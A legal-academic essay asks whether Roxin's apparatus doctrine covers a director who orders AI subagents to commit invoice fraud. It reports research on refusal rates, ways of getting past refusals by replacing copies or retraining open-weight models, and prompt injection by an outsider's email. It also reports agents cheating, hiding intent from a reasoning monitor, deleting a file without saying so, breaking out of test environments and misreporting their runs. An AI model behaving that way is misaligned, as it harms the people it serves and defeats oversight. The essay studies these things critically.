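Roxin's condition of detachment from the law would exclude most AI systems of this kind, because they run inside companies that operate lawfully. Roxin required detachment because a leader can be sure of obedience only if subordinates cannot fall back on the law. According to Kretschmer, members of an organisation without that protection are more likely to comply because they fear arbitrary sanctions and trust that nobody will punish them for the crime.

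An employee of a lawful company is in a different position. Kretschmer takes Volkswagen's diesel scandal as an example of unlawful business policy and argues that a state under the rule of law expects employees to refuse to take part and to report it. Labour law protects them from unjustified dismissal, and a working compliance system gives them a place to report wrongdoing. He points out that even soldiers in the German army must not follow an order that would involve committing a crime.

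This picture is a little optimistic about employees, who may lose a promotion or a job long before a court helps them. But it explains why a manager who orders a fraud cannot be as certain of success as a dictator who orders a killing. When a state orders the killing, the institutions that should protect someone who refuses are part of the apparatus.

Detachment can also happen gradually. The Peruvian judges in the Fujimori case, whom Kretschmer quotes, described two ways a state can break with the law. It may openly replace the legal order, or it may start with particular crimes and gradually disable the bodies that are supposed to check it. They considered the gradual way worse because it keeps an appearance of legitimacy. Roxin also accepts that an army or a secret service can be detached within a state that otherwise keeps its laws.

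A department of a lawful company could commit fraud for years, silence the auditors and drive out everyone who objected. Roxin still rejected extending the doctrine to businesses. The best defence of his position is that the law outside the company continues to apply, so an employee can go to the police. Going to the police would do little good in a state whose own leadership has arranged the killings.

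Koch (2008), in *Grundfälle zur mittelbaren Täterschaft, § 25 I Alt. 2 StGB*, sets a stricter test than Roxin. He thinks the leader must be able to guarantee that the executor will escape punishment, which only a state can do. He would therefore limit the doctrine to crimes organised by states and convict the head of a terrorist network as an instigator. On this view, the Peruvian courts should not have used the doctrine against Guzmán, and Roxin was wrong about Murder, Inc. Koch's test seems too narrow, since a group that kills deserters can secure obedience without promising impunity.

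All these arguments concern people, who can be frightened or protected, whereas a subagent has no job to lose and no labour court to turn to. The condition still matters when the executors are software, because its purpose was to find out whether some rule outside the leader's control gives the executor a way to refuse, and AI systems can have such a rule. The sales director's company uses an outside developer's model, and if the developer has trained the model to refuse fraud, the director cannot remove that refusal just by giving an order. The training would then give the subagent a way to refuse, as a law against shooting would have done for Roxin's border guards.

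The comparison changes if someone downloads a model with open weights, which anybody can run and modify, and retrains it until it no longer refuses. That person has removed the outside rule, so their set of agents would be closer to a detached apparatus in Roxin's sense, even if the business that owns the computers otherwise obeyed the law.

### The "framework conditions" test

The German Federal Court of Justice did not share Roxin's concern. Its test in the 1994 Defence Council judgment relied on "framework conditions", the organisational structures that let a leader's contribution set off regular processes. The judges expected to find such conditions in businesses and business-like organisations as well as in states and chains of command. The leader must also know of these circumstances, exploit the executor's readiness to commit the offence, and want the result as the outcome of their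 own action.

Scholars argued for years about whether the judges had adopted Roxin's theory or Friedrich-Christian Schroeder's, which relied on the executor's settled resolve. Rotsch (2007), in *Der ökonomische Täterbegriff*, concludes that the judges had adopted neither and had created a new form of perpetration. He quotes one of them, Armin Nack, who later explained that they had agreed the test had to cover the most practically important case, in which the head of a business sets a crime in motion, especially fraud on suppliers.

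Nack's example was a business owner whose employees go on ordering goods that the business cannot pay for. Some employees believe that the bills will be paid, while others have spent months putting off angry suppliers and know that they will not be. The owner gives no specific instructions and relies on the business running as usual. In Nack's words, "the boss was the fraudster". He thought it inappropriate to make the owner's role depend on what each employee knew, which in practice would be impossible to find out.

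Interchangeability did not suit this purpose. A small firm depends on the people who know how it works, and its owner cannot replace them at will or count on others to act as he wishes. Kretschmer doubts that the court's test differs much from Roxin's except for the condition of detachment, because judges could treat interchangeability as part of an organisation's structure. Nack's account suggests the difference was larger and deliberate.

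Later cases show how far the test reaches. In one that Koch describes, the managing director of an insolvent company kept it trading, and an employee who knew of the insolvency ordered goods worth 50,000 euros. Nobody could prove that the director had told the employee to place the orders, so the director could not be convicted of instigation. The Federal Court instead held the director to be an indirect perpetrator of the fraud.

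Another case is closer to the sales director's. A man who wanted to enter the property business raised money from small investors by promising high returns and concealing the risk. He did not meet the investors but trained agents to sell to them. He later became insolvent. The Federal Court based its finding of control on the training sessions, in which he had set the contract terms and told the agents how to deal with potential customers.

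Rotsch cites two more cases. In the first, members of the management board of the shipbuilding group Bremer Vulkan had set up a central system for managing the money of the group's companies. After the group collapsed, the Federal Court held that they could well be indirect perpetrators if they had knowingly endangered the subsidiaries' existence. In the second, a lawyer had arranged to pay a public official for tracing people's addresses, and the lawyer's staff then placed the individual requests. The court treated the arrangement as a single act of organisation that gave the lawyer control over the resulting bribery. It did not need to decide whether the staff knew that the man was an official.

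Koch mainly objects that courts can use the test in place of missing evidence. In the insolvency case, the court could not show that the director had caused the employee's decision, yet it convicted him under a category that is supposed to require more control than instigation does. The court had also justified the doctrine in 1994 on the ground that a leader's orders succeed almost automatically, and nothing comparable guarantees success in an ordinary firm. Koch says it is reasonable to expect employees to reject unlawful requests.

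Rotsch calls the result an "economic" concept of the perpetrator in two senses, since it applies to businesses and saves judges work. The organiser becomes the perpetrator whether or not the employees commit a crime. He warns that courts reasoning this way decide by intuition and fit the theory to the result. Kretschmer agrees that difficulties of proof should not determine what the law means. Since instigators face the same penalty as perpetrators, a court that rejects the test can still punish a manager fully if it can prove that the manager caused the crime.

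The critics have the stronger doctrinal argument. If a leader's control rests on the certainty that the organisation will produce the result, courts cannot drop both interchangeability and detachment from the law as requirements without replacing them with another source of certainty. But Nack had a good practical point. Someone who builds a business process knowing that it will defraud people is badly described as a bystander who prompted an employee.

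### The sales director under each view

The difference between the views is easiest to see if 40 human employees replace the subagents. In variant A they send the false invoices on the director's order. On Roxin's view, the company is not detached from the law, so the director instigated the employees who knew that nobody had made the visits. For employees who believed the invoices were genuine, the director is an ordinary indirect perpetrator, like the doctor with the syringe. The Federal Court would treat the director as an indirect perpetrator for all the employees, whatever they knew, because the director set up the process, knew what it would do and wanted the money.

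Subagents cannot be guilty, so if they replace the employees, the sorting is unnecessary on any view. On Teichmann's reading of the German code, neither the framework test nor Roxin's test applies to software, and the director in variant A is a direct perpetrator. The law-firm case is still a useful comparison. If one arrangement with an official can be a single act that covers many later requests by staff, a court could also treat Monday's order as one act, however many invoices the 40 subagents sent.

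The framework test would be most tempting and most dangerous in Variant B. The sales director set a target, and the software then ran as it normally does. The insolvent company's director had not given a specific order either, but he knew that his company could not pay, whereas the sales director did not know that the orchestrator would invent repair visits. A court that inferred the fraudulent purpose from the set-up alone would make the mistake that Koch describes.

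In variant C, the honest director does not meet the test, and the outsider nearly does. The outsider used the structure of someone else's company, knew that a message placed in its mailbox could set off its ordinary invoicing process, and wanted the resulting money. Apart from the executor being software, it is hard to find anything in the court's wording that excludes the outsider. Roxin's theory clearly excludes the outsider, who has no position in the company and no power to command anyone there.

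## Interchangeable subordinates and identical copies of a model

Each subordinate can still refuse to kill, but subordinates are interchangeable, so Roxin's leader can count on another to carry out the crime. In *Indirect Perpetration and Organisationsherrschaft*, a doctoral thesis on the ICC's use of the doctrine, Lanza explains that interchangeability makes up for the leader's lack of actual control over any one executor. The organisation therefore needs enough members to replace anyone who refuses, as the ICC's pre-trial judges also required in the Katanga case.

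When a subagent refuses a task, an orchestrator can start another within seconds and hardly ever runs out of replacements. AI systems therefore seem to meet the condition of interchangeable subordinates better than any army, although the replacement is usually a copy of the model that refused.

### Objections to interchangeability

An organisation may have many replacements but none at hand at the moment of the crime. In an example from Ambos that Lanza reports, no second guard would have been ready to take over if an East German border guard had refused to shoot someone trying to flee. Herzberg argued more generally that an executor who is alone with the victim can let the victim go. Roxin replied that a guard in an extermination camp could hardly ever have prevented a death by refusing. He argued that the regime had its guards at the Berlin Wall watch each other, because a border that soldiers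 could quietly leave open would not have worked. He counted an escape that a guard deliberately allowed as a breakdown of the organisation.

Roxin's reply works for the camps, but at the Wall it relies on something other than interchangeability, because surveillance puts pressure on the guard who is there and does not supply another. According to Lanza, Langneff, who wrote a monograph on the doctrine, would assess interchangeability when the leader gives the order, not when someone carries it out. That suits a standing order to shoot, which many guards will apply over the years, better than it suits the case of one fugitive on one night.

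Friedrich-Christian Schroeder objected that some crimes need a specialist whom the leader cannot replace. Roxin accepted that in such cases the leader is only an instigator, unless he makes a threat serious enough to excuse the specialist. Anyone can hire a specialist, so the organisation adds nothing to the leader's control. In the same way, a criminal organisation that orders forged passports from an outside workshop only instigates the forgery.

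This answer is consistent, but it makes the leader's status depend on how hard it was to find someone for the job. The head of a secret service could be the perpetrator of one murder and the instigator of another that he ordered on the same day. The answer also fits poorly with the Staschynskij case, which Roxin had wanted his theory to cover. If few Soviet agents could have done what Staschynskij did with his poison pistol, his superiors would be instigators, not perpetrators.

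Joachim Renzikowski, another German criminal lawyer, accepted that replacements can guarantee the result but denied that this gives the leader control over the person who acted, because what other people would have done is only a hypothesis. Roxin thought this would be right if the executor were the leader's instrument. But he argued that the instrument is the organisation, and that the availability of other executors is a fact about the organisation rather than a hypothesis.

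Roxin is right that the reserves exist. But if the first guard obeys, the reserves play no part, so they explain only why the leader could be confident that the crime would happen, not how the leader got that guard to act. Whether that is enough depends on the disputed fourth step of Roxin's argument, that a leader who can rely on a crime happening controls it.

Ambos saw a further difficulty with mid-level officers. They too must be interchangeable for the leader to control them, but Ambos doubted that an officer whom the leader can replace at will really controls the people below. One answer is that a brigade commander controls the brigade for as long as he holds the post, even if he may lose it tomorrow.

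The Peruvian scholar Iván Meini, whom Lanza quotes, called interchangeability no more than "a statistic data" expressing how likely the crime is to succeed. He meant this as a criticism, but his description also suggests a way to test the condition, because one can calculate how much replacements improve the leader's chances of success.

### How software replaces an executor

A system can replace a subagent by restarting it with the same prompt, giving its task to another copy of the same model, or calling a different model. Anthropic's tool restarts subagents that stall, but this would not normally apply to a subagent that refuses, because a refusal is an answer. Whether another subagent then gets the task depends on the orchestrator or on the script it wrote. Replacement is therefore easy but not automatic, and a system may simply record that one task produced no result.

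Copies of a model mostly have no equivalent of Schroeder's specialists, because they all have the same skills. The nearest equivalent is a subagent with access that the others lack, such as the only one connected to the billing system, and the deployer can give that access to another. The problem of the lone border guard is also smaller, because a fugitive who has crossed the border is gone, whereas if one subagent declines to send a false invoice on Monday, another can send it on Tuesday.

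Replacing an executor who refuses helps a leader only if the new one might comply. Human subordinates differ in conscience, fear and ambition, and a commander learns over time which of them are willing. Copies of a model do not differ in these ways, because they share everything they learned in training. If they receive the same task, their responses can differ mainly because a language model chooses its words with some randomness, the amount of which is controlled by a setting called temperature.

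A model's provider can also block a kind of request, which stops every copy that sends it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tested AI agents on biosecurity tasks, counted these blocks separately from the model's own refusals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns more generally that using several agents as a safeguard against error fails when they share a base model, training or prompts. These shared features also limit how well a leader can guard against refusal by using several agents.

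### The chance that at least one complies

Suppose each subordinate refuses a certain order with probability 0.8, and the leader offers the task to one after another until somebody accepts. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all *n* refuse is 0.8ⁿ, so the chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. This is 0.67 for five subordinates and 0.99 for 20, so a leader of 20 can be almost certain that someone will comply, even though each subordinate would probably refuse.

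If the subordinates are copies that always decide alike, the first answer determines all the others, so the chance stays at 0.2 whether the leader has one copy or a thousand. If the copies are equally likely to decide independently or alike, the chance is the average of the two cases.

| Subordinates available | Independent decisions | All decide alike | Even chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
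| 5 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 40 | over 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

In the last column, adding copies cannot raise the chance above 0.6. Roxin's argument depends on something like the second column, in which a large enough organisation overcomes its members' reluctance. Real soldiers are not fully independent either, since they share training and propaganda, but a commander who knows his men can go straight to a willing one.

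The same numbers lead to a different result in variant A, where the sales director's order became 40 separate tasks. Suppose each subagent gets one task and nobody replaces those that refuse. On average, eight of the 40 comply, whether or not their decisions are independent. If they are independent, the director can expect roughly eight batches of false invoices and will almost certainly get at least one. If the subagents all decide alike, all 40 comply with a probability of one in five, and otherwise no invoices go out.

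### How alike copies decide

A model with an average refusal rate of 0.8 might refuse each request eight times out of ten, in which case asking again would often succeed. Or it might refuse the same eight requests out of ten every time and always accept the other two, in which case asking again would make no difference.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested this directly by putting 876 harmful requests to four small models, 20 times each, with different random seeds and temperatures. On average the models refused between 78.5 and 92.5 per cent of the time, close to the 0.8 assumed above. Another model classified each response as refusal, partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model tested, 18 to 28 per cent of requests got more than one kind of response across the 20 attempts. Responses varied most for borderline requests, such as those for copyrighted text.

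Larsen's results suggest that copies decide alike on most requests, but that on perhaps a quarter the next copy may decide differently. That figure overstates a leader's chances of getting another copy to comply, because some of the changes were only between a refusal and a partial answer, and a few came from inconsistent sorting of the responses.

*BLINDSPOT* (2026) offers similar evidence for agents that use tools over long tasks. It ran each adversarial test case up to ten times and counted the cases in which at least one run ended in an unsafe action. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the share rose from 3 per cent with one run to 11 per cent with ten, and for the older GPT-4o from 23 to 51 per cent. Ten independent runs at the single-run rates would have raised the shares to about 26 and 93 per cent, while identical runs would have left them unchanged. The actual increases were between a third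 and two fifths of those expected from independent runs.

Assuming an even chance of either regime therefore somewhat overstates the leader's chance. As a rough guide, giving independence a weight of a quarter, as Larsen's results suggest, lowers the chance with 20 copies from 0.59 to 0.40. A weight of two fifths, the upper end for *BLINDSPOT*, gives 0.52. Neither work tested requests to send false invoices, and the weight would vary with how plainly criminal the task looks.

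Copies of the same model also tended to make the same mistakes in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), which had small models answer questions with one right and one wrong option. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.68, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 that they always err together. By a standard formula, *N* agents whose errors correlate at ρ are equivalent to *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 forecasters, and 40 copies to hardly more.

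Begin and colleagues also found that preference training, in which a developer trains a model towards the answers that a person or another model preferred, raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. Developers use similar training to teach models to refuse harmful requests, so it may make copies refuse the same requests as well as err on the same questions, though Begin and colleagues did not measure refusals.

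### Calling a different model

Different models are also not fully independent, because they often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model.

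These results are weaker evidence about refusals than they seem. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions about Colombian law, but a majority vote could not use this because nothing showed which model to believe. A leader needs only one executor to carry out the order, and can see which one did. Similar models may therefore still be fairly good replacements for one that refuses, even though majority voting among them works poorly.

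A simulation by Kim and colleagues closely resembles the refusal calculation. Twenty firms ranked the same applicants, and each interviewed its top quarter. If the firms had ranked at random and independently, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent received none. If each applicant represents a task and an interview represents compliance, using 20 different models instead of one raises the chance that at least one complies from 0.25 to about 0.8, which is well short of certainty but much higher than with 20 identical copies. The comparison is imperfect because some applicants were unsuitable for the job, just as nearly every model may refuse a plainly criminal order.

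Direct comparisons also show that different models' refusals only partly overlap. In *FalseReject* (2025), a study of excessive refusals, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67 per cent of the requests that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77 per cent of those that Claude refused. *PowerBench* (2026) gave 24 models requests that would shift power from one party to another, and their average refusal rates ranged from 1.3 to 35.2 per cent. Models that refused more of one type of request also tended to refuse more of the others.

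Even models from the same developer can differ sharply. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused every call in some harmless decision-making tests, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused none.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that when models rarely disagree, a statistical analysis may attribute their agreement to the difficulty of the questions instead of to their shared behaviour. Copies of a model may likewise refuse a task because it is plainly criminal or because of how their developer trained them. The difference is unimportant to someone who has only those copies, because the next one will probably refuse in either case. Someone who can call other developers' models will probably meet the same refusal in the first case, but may not in the second.

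Interchangeability in Roxin's sense therefore depends more on the choice of models than on the number of subagents. A director whose company has connected only one model cannot overcome its refusal by starting more copies, except in borderline cases. The developer largely determined during training whether the model would refuse. A deployer who can choose among many models, or retrain one, is closer to the leader who replaces an unwilling subordinate with a willing one.

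Uniformity can also help the director. In Herzberg's example, some officials could save lives by warning people of round-ups because they differed from their colleagues. If the model behind the 40 subagents accepts the fraudulent order, the director needs no replacements, and there may be no subagent that dissents and warns a customer.

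## Automatic compliance and how far AI agents carry out orders

A leader needs replacements only when somebody fails to carry out an order. In Roxin's apparatus this should be rare because of automatic compliance, which means that the way the organisation works all but guarantees that members carry out orders. An order can still go wrong. A soldier told to burn down a house may refuse, may be willing but never find the house, or may burn it down and then loot the house next door, which nobody ordered.

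Lawyers have argued mostly about the soldier who refuses an order, because his free decision seems to break the leader's control. AI agents often fail in other ways, either because they cannot do the task or because they do things that the person who gave the order ruled out or plainly would not want. Compliance therefore has to cover willingness to accept the order, ability to do the task, and staying within the order. An agent can be excellent at one of these and poor at another.

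Courts have set no numerical threshold for automatic compliance. In the ICC passages collected by Case Matrix Network, an online service for lawyers, judges compare a subordinate to "a mere gear in a giant machine" but name no percentage. They could hardly have measured a compliance rate, because nobody can give a militia the same order a hundred times and count the refusals. An expert witness could do roughly that with an AI system by repeatedly giving the same model the same order in a copy of the company's set-up. The result would depend on how closely the copy matched the original, because agents' behaviour can change a great deal with what they read while carrying out an order.

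### Training recruits and training models

The ICC's pre-trial judges in the Katanga case accepted that a leader can also secure automatic compliance through harsh training, such as teaching abducted children to shoot, pillage, rape and kill. Such training shapes the person who will carry out the order, so the leader does not need a replacement ready.

Training a language model has a similar effect. The developer shapes how the model responds to instructions before any customer gives one, and every copy behaves according to that training. A developer can therefore make a model more or less obedient without threats.

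The comparison is weaker on whom the executor obeys. Kony's recruits learned to obey Kony and his commanders, whereas a model learns to follow whoever is in the position of a legitimate operator or user, and sometimes follows people who are not. In variant C, the subagent mistakes an outsider's email for part of its task. A recruit, however willing, who obeyed any stranger's note would endanger his own commander.

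The training also differs in purpose, since an armed group trains children to commit crimes, while commercial developers train their models to refuse to commit at least some crimes. Someone who retrains an open-weight model until it stops refusing is both trainer and commander, and comes closest to what the pre-trial judges described.

Training can also teach unwanted behaviour, because developers often reward a model for passing an automated check, which also rewards it for tricking the check. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes earlier work in which researchers trained agents with a monitor that read their written reasoning for signs of cheating. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid the intention. A developer who sees no sign of disobedience may therefore have trained the model to conceal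 it.

### Willingness to carry out a dishonest order

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared human and machine agents using a game in which players privately roll a die ten times and earn one US cent for each point they report, so they can earn more by lying. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent that would report for them. Another 975 people acted as human agents and earned more if they followed their instructions. Four language models received the same kind of instructions.

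Human and AI agents nearly always obeyed an instruction to be honest. When told to cheat as much as possible, many of the human agents still reported honestly, even though it cost them money. The models mostly cheated, at a rate of 79 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.3 and 98 per cent for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models also complied with instructions written for people, so the wording did not explain the difference.

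The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax game, in which players who hid income reduced a donation to the Red Cross. Across the two games, people carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully. Models carried out about 95 per cent in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game.

The human compliance rates are too low for what Roxin would have called an apparatus, but they probably understate compliance in a real organisation. The human agents were strangers to the person instructing them and had no superior, career, comrades or shared cause to create the pressures that Roxin grouped under heightened readiness to act. The models' compliance rate in the die game would satisfy almost any reading of "near-automatic obedience", although the stakes were a few cents and all four models date from 2024 or earlier.

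Recent models refuse much more often when the crime is grave. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures how often an attacker can trick a model into helping with chemical or biological weapons. Single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In a public competition in November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 to 11.4 per cent across 24 models.

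Models refuse less extreme requests less consistently, as the wide spread of refusal rates in *PowerBench* showed. A false invoice for a repair visit is presumably closer to the tax game than to nerve gas, so the sales director in variant A would have a fair chance of obedience but could not count on it. Roxin had the reverse pattern in mind, since the Nazi apparatus was built to carry out the gravest crimes. A commercial model is more dependable for petty dishonesty than for crimes of that kind.

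A deployer can lower the compliance rate. Köbis and colleagues tried adding messages against cheating, either to the model's general instructions or at the end of the person's own instructions. A reminder that dishonesty violates fairness did less than an outright ban on misreporting die rolls, and the ban worked best at the end of the person's instructions. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, responded most. The sales director's company could have its software add to every task a ban on billing for unrecorded visits, since the director would have no reason to add one.

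In a supplementary experiment, participants chose an agent after seeing its earlier die reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A leader who can choose between models may therefore be able to select one for the kind of compliance that an armed group instils through training.

### Ability to complete the task

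An agent that is willing to carry out an order may still fail to do so. In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues examined records of multi-agent systems at work and sorted the failures into 14 types, grouped under poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results. An agent might ignore what another had told it, repeat finished steps, or stop before the job was done. The models were much weaker than today's, but dividing work between agents still creates opportunities for these mistakes.

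OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more recent estimates of how often agents finish tasks set by the company's own researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The share also varied by type of work, from 25 per cent for writing the code that runs models for users to 79 per cent for watching training runs for problems. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned, so the rise does not measure improvement in the agents alone.

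A 46 per cent success rate is too low for automatic compliance, but that figure comes from research tasks at one of the leading AI companies, done without human help. The director's fraud involves reading a customer's file and writing an invoice, which takes a person a few minutes. An agent's limited ability is a much smaller obstacle to that fraud than it would be to a crime that needs hours of skilled, connected work.

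Small failure rates add up when every step has to succeed. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. Twenty steps at 99 per cent each all succeed 82 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent only 36 per cent of the time. A system that notices a failed step and tries it again recovers most of the loss:

| Success rate of each step | All 20 steps succeed | All 20 succeed, with one retry of any failed step |
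|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | over 99% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% |
| 90% | 12% | 82% |

The last column assumes that the system detects every failure and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Either assumption may be wrong, because a misreading of a customer file may look correct, and a copy of the same model may well misread the file again.

The director's chances are better here because the fraud runs in parallel. If each of the 40 subagents succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all 40 succeed is only 13 per cent, but on average 38 of them do. The director does not need all 40, because each false invoice that a customer pays is a completed fraud. In the same way, the Nazi killing programme could be almost certain to succeed as a whole even though, as Herzberg stressed, some of its intended victims survived.

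### Staying within the order

Reward hacking, or cheating, means reaching a goal by a route that the task forbids or was never meant to allow. Gray Swan tests each of 20 models on 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

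Cheating rates differ widely between models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent, while Faisal reports 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same tests, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1 per cent each. According to Faisal, the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The developer is therefore a useful guide to whether a model will keep to an order, though an incomplete one, since these three Google models differ widely from each other.

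Even a low cheating rate matters when many agents work at once. If 40 subagents each cheated independently in 0.8 per cent of runs, the chance that at least one cheated would be 27 per cent. At 4.1 per cent it would be 81 per cent, and at 62.8 per cent about 25 of the 40 would cheat. These figures probably overstate the risk in ordinary office work, because Gray Swan's scenarios give the agent an opportunity to cheat. Copies of one model also tend to make similar decisions, which would make it more likely that none cheat or that many do.

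AI models that cheat on a task can end up attacking systems outside it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking exercises in which they must find a hidden code inside a simulated network, with rules about which systems they may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model broke the rules in some runs, and that more capable models were neither clearly better nor clearly worse at following them. When a configuration mistake made one exercise impossible to solve, the model working on it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, and set off a security alert. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

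Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating overall but does not stop it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0 per cent to 8.5 per cent under the harshest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more. Some agents stopped searching the internet for solutions and probed the testing system instead.

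A person in command normally learns from subordinates' reports whether they followed the order, but agents' reports on this are unreliable. When AISI asked models about their own runs, the models did not consistently admit to cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. The sales director, who sees only a revenue figure on Friday, would have to check the invoices to find out.

Vaid's experiments show how much an agent's discipline depends on the other agents around it. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 agents programming problems with one faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. When they could see a record in which the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent did. Marking cheats as rejected did not always stop agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but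 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still copied the idea.

The effect resembles the pressure to fit in that Roxin described among members of an apparatus, but in Vaid's experiments it worked against the person in command, whose instructions prohibited cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Objections from honest agents also reduced cheating. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

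Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the rates may not apply to invoices. The 40 subagents in the director's system also work separately and would not see each other's invoices unless the deployer gave them a shared record. With a shared record, if one subagent successfully invented a visit, the others could copy it.

Reports from ordinary use suggest the same kinds of trouble. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from public posts, classing 43 per cent as overeagerness and 17 per cent as destructive actions, and rating 3.4 per cent as severe. These figures don't show how common such trouble is, because people post when something has gone wrong and the number of uneventful runs is unknown.

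Variant B is hard to place because the director set a goal without any limits. An orchestrator that invents repair visits to reach a revenue target is doing what Gray Swan's agent did with the shared storage. But if the director had wanted revenue by any means, the orchestrator would not have departed from the order. Köbis and colleagues found that many people welcome such vagueness. In an experiment with 597 participants, 95 per cent of those who reported their own die rolls were honest, compared with 75 per cent of those who had to write out which number a machine should report for each roll and about 15 per cent of those who only set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

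These measurements have mixed implications for the apparatus doctrine. A model that never departs from its instructions gives more control to whoever writes them, including someone who writes a criminal order. The kind of rule-keeping that Gray Swan rewards is desirable in an honest company, but under a fraudster it would supply the automatic compliance that Katanga's militia lacked.

### Whether AI agents should refuse unlawful orders

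Leaders have always depended on people who can disobey them. A president who wants opponents killed needs gunmen, drivers and clerks, any of whom may refuse, warn the victim or testify later. The law relies on this ability to disobey when it punishes subordinates who carry out criminal orders.

In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued that AI agents could remove the check that human subordinates provide when they refuse illegal orders. An agent that served its user loyally and ignored the law would be an "AI henchman", with no conscience or fear of prison. They propose that governments require developers to build agents that refuse illegal actions, above all those that violate the core of constitutional and criminal law. They would also place legal duties directly on the agents. Earlier scholars had imagined translating statutes into computer code, which O'Keefe and colleagues consider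 unnecessary because language models can read laws and reason about them.

Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, made the political version of the argument in the same year. Anyone seizing power has so far needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. If AI systems did their work, a head of state or the head of an AI company could seize power with very few people. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, military systems that follow the law rather than one person's wishes, and audits that look for hidden loyalties in models.

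One objection is that the law itself may be criminal. A state committed the worst crimes Roxin had in mind, and an agent that followed the Nazi state's orders as if they were law would have been its ideal executor. O'Keefe and colleagues' emphasis on constitutional law answers this objection only while a constitution is still in force. The Peruvian judges' approach would go further because it also measures a state against international law. The objection has less force against Davidson's proposal, because people who seize power usually have to break existing law before they can rewrite it. Agents that refused to help them break it would matter even if they became useless once the law was rewritten.

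Agents can also misjudge the law, and may refuse lawful work, such as a harsh but legal demand for payment, or accept something that a lawyer would recognise as fraud. A duty to refuse only clear and serious crimes would reduce wrongful refusals but let doubtful cases through. Criminal law in many countries treats soldiers similarly, making it harder for them to rely on an order as a defence if it was obviously illegal.

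A more serious difficulty is that a subagent may see too little to judge whether its task is fraudulent. Given a customer's name, a price and the words "repair visit, 12 March", it has no reason to suspect that the visit never happened. The nurse with the poisoned syringe was in the same position, and a stricter duty to refuse would not have helped her. The fraud would have to be stopped by the orchestrator, which received the director's order, or by a check that compares invoices with records of visits. In variant B the orchestrator invented the fraud, so only the check would help.

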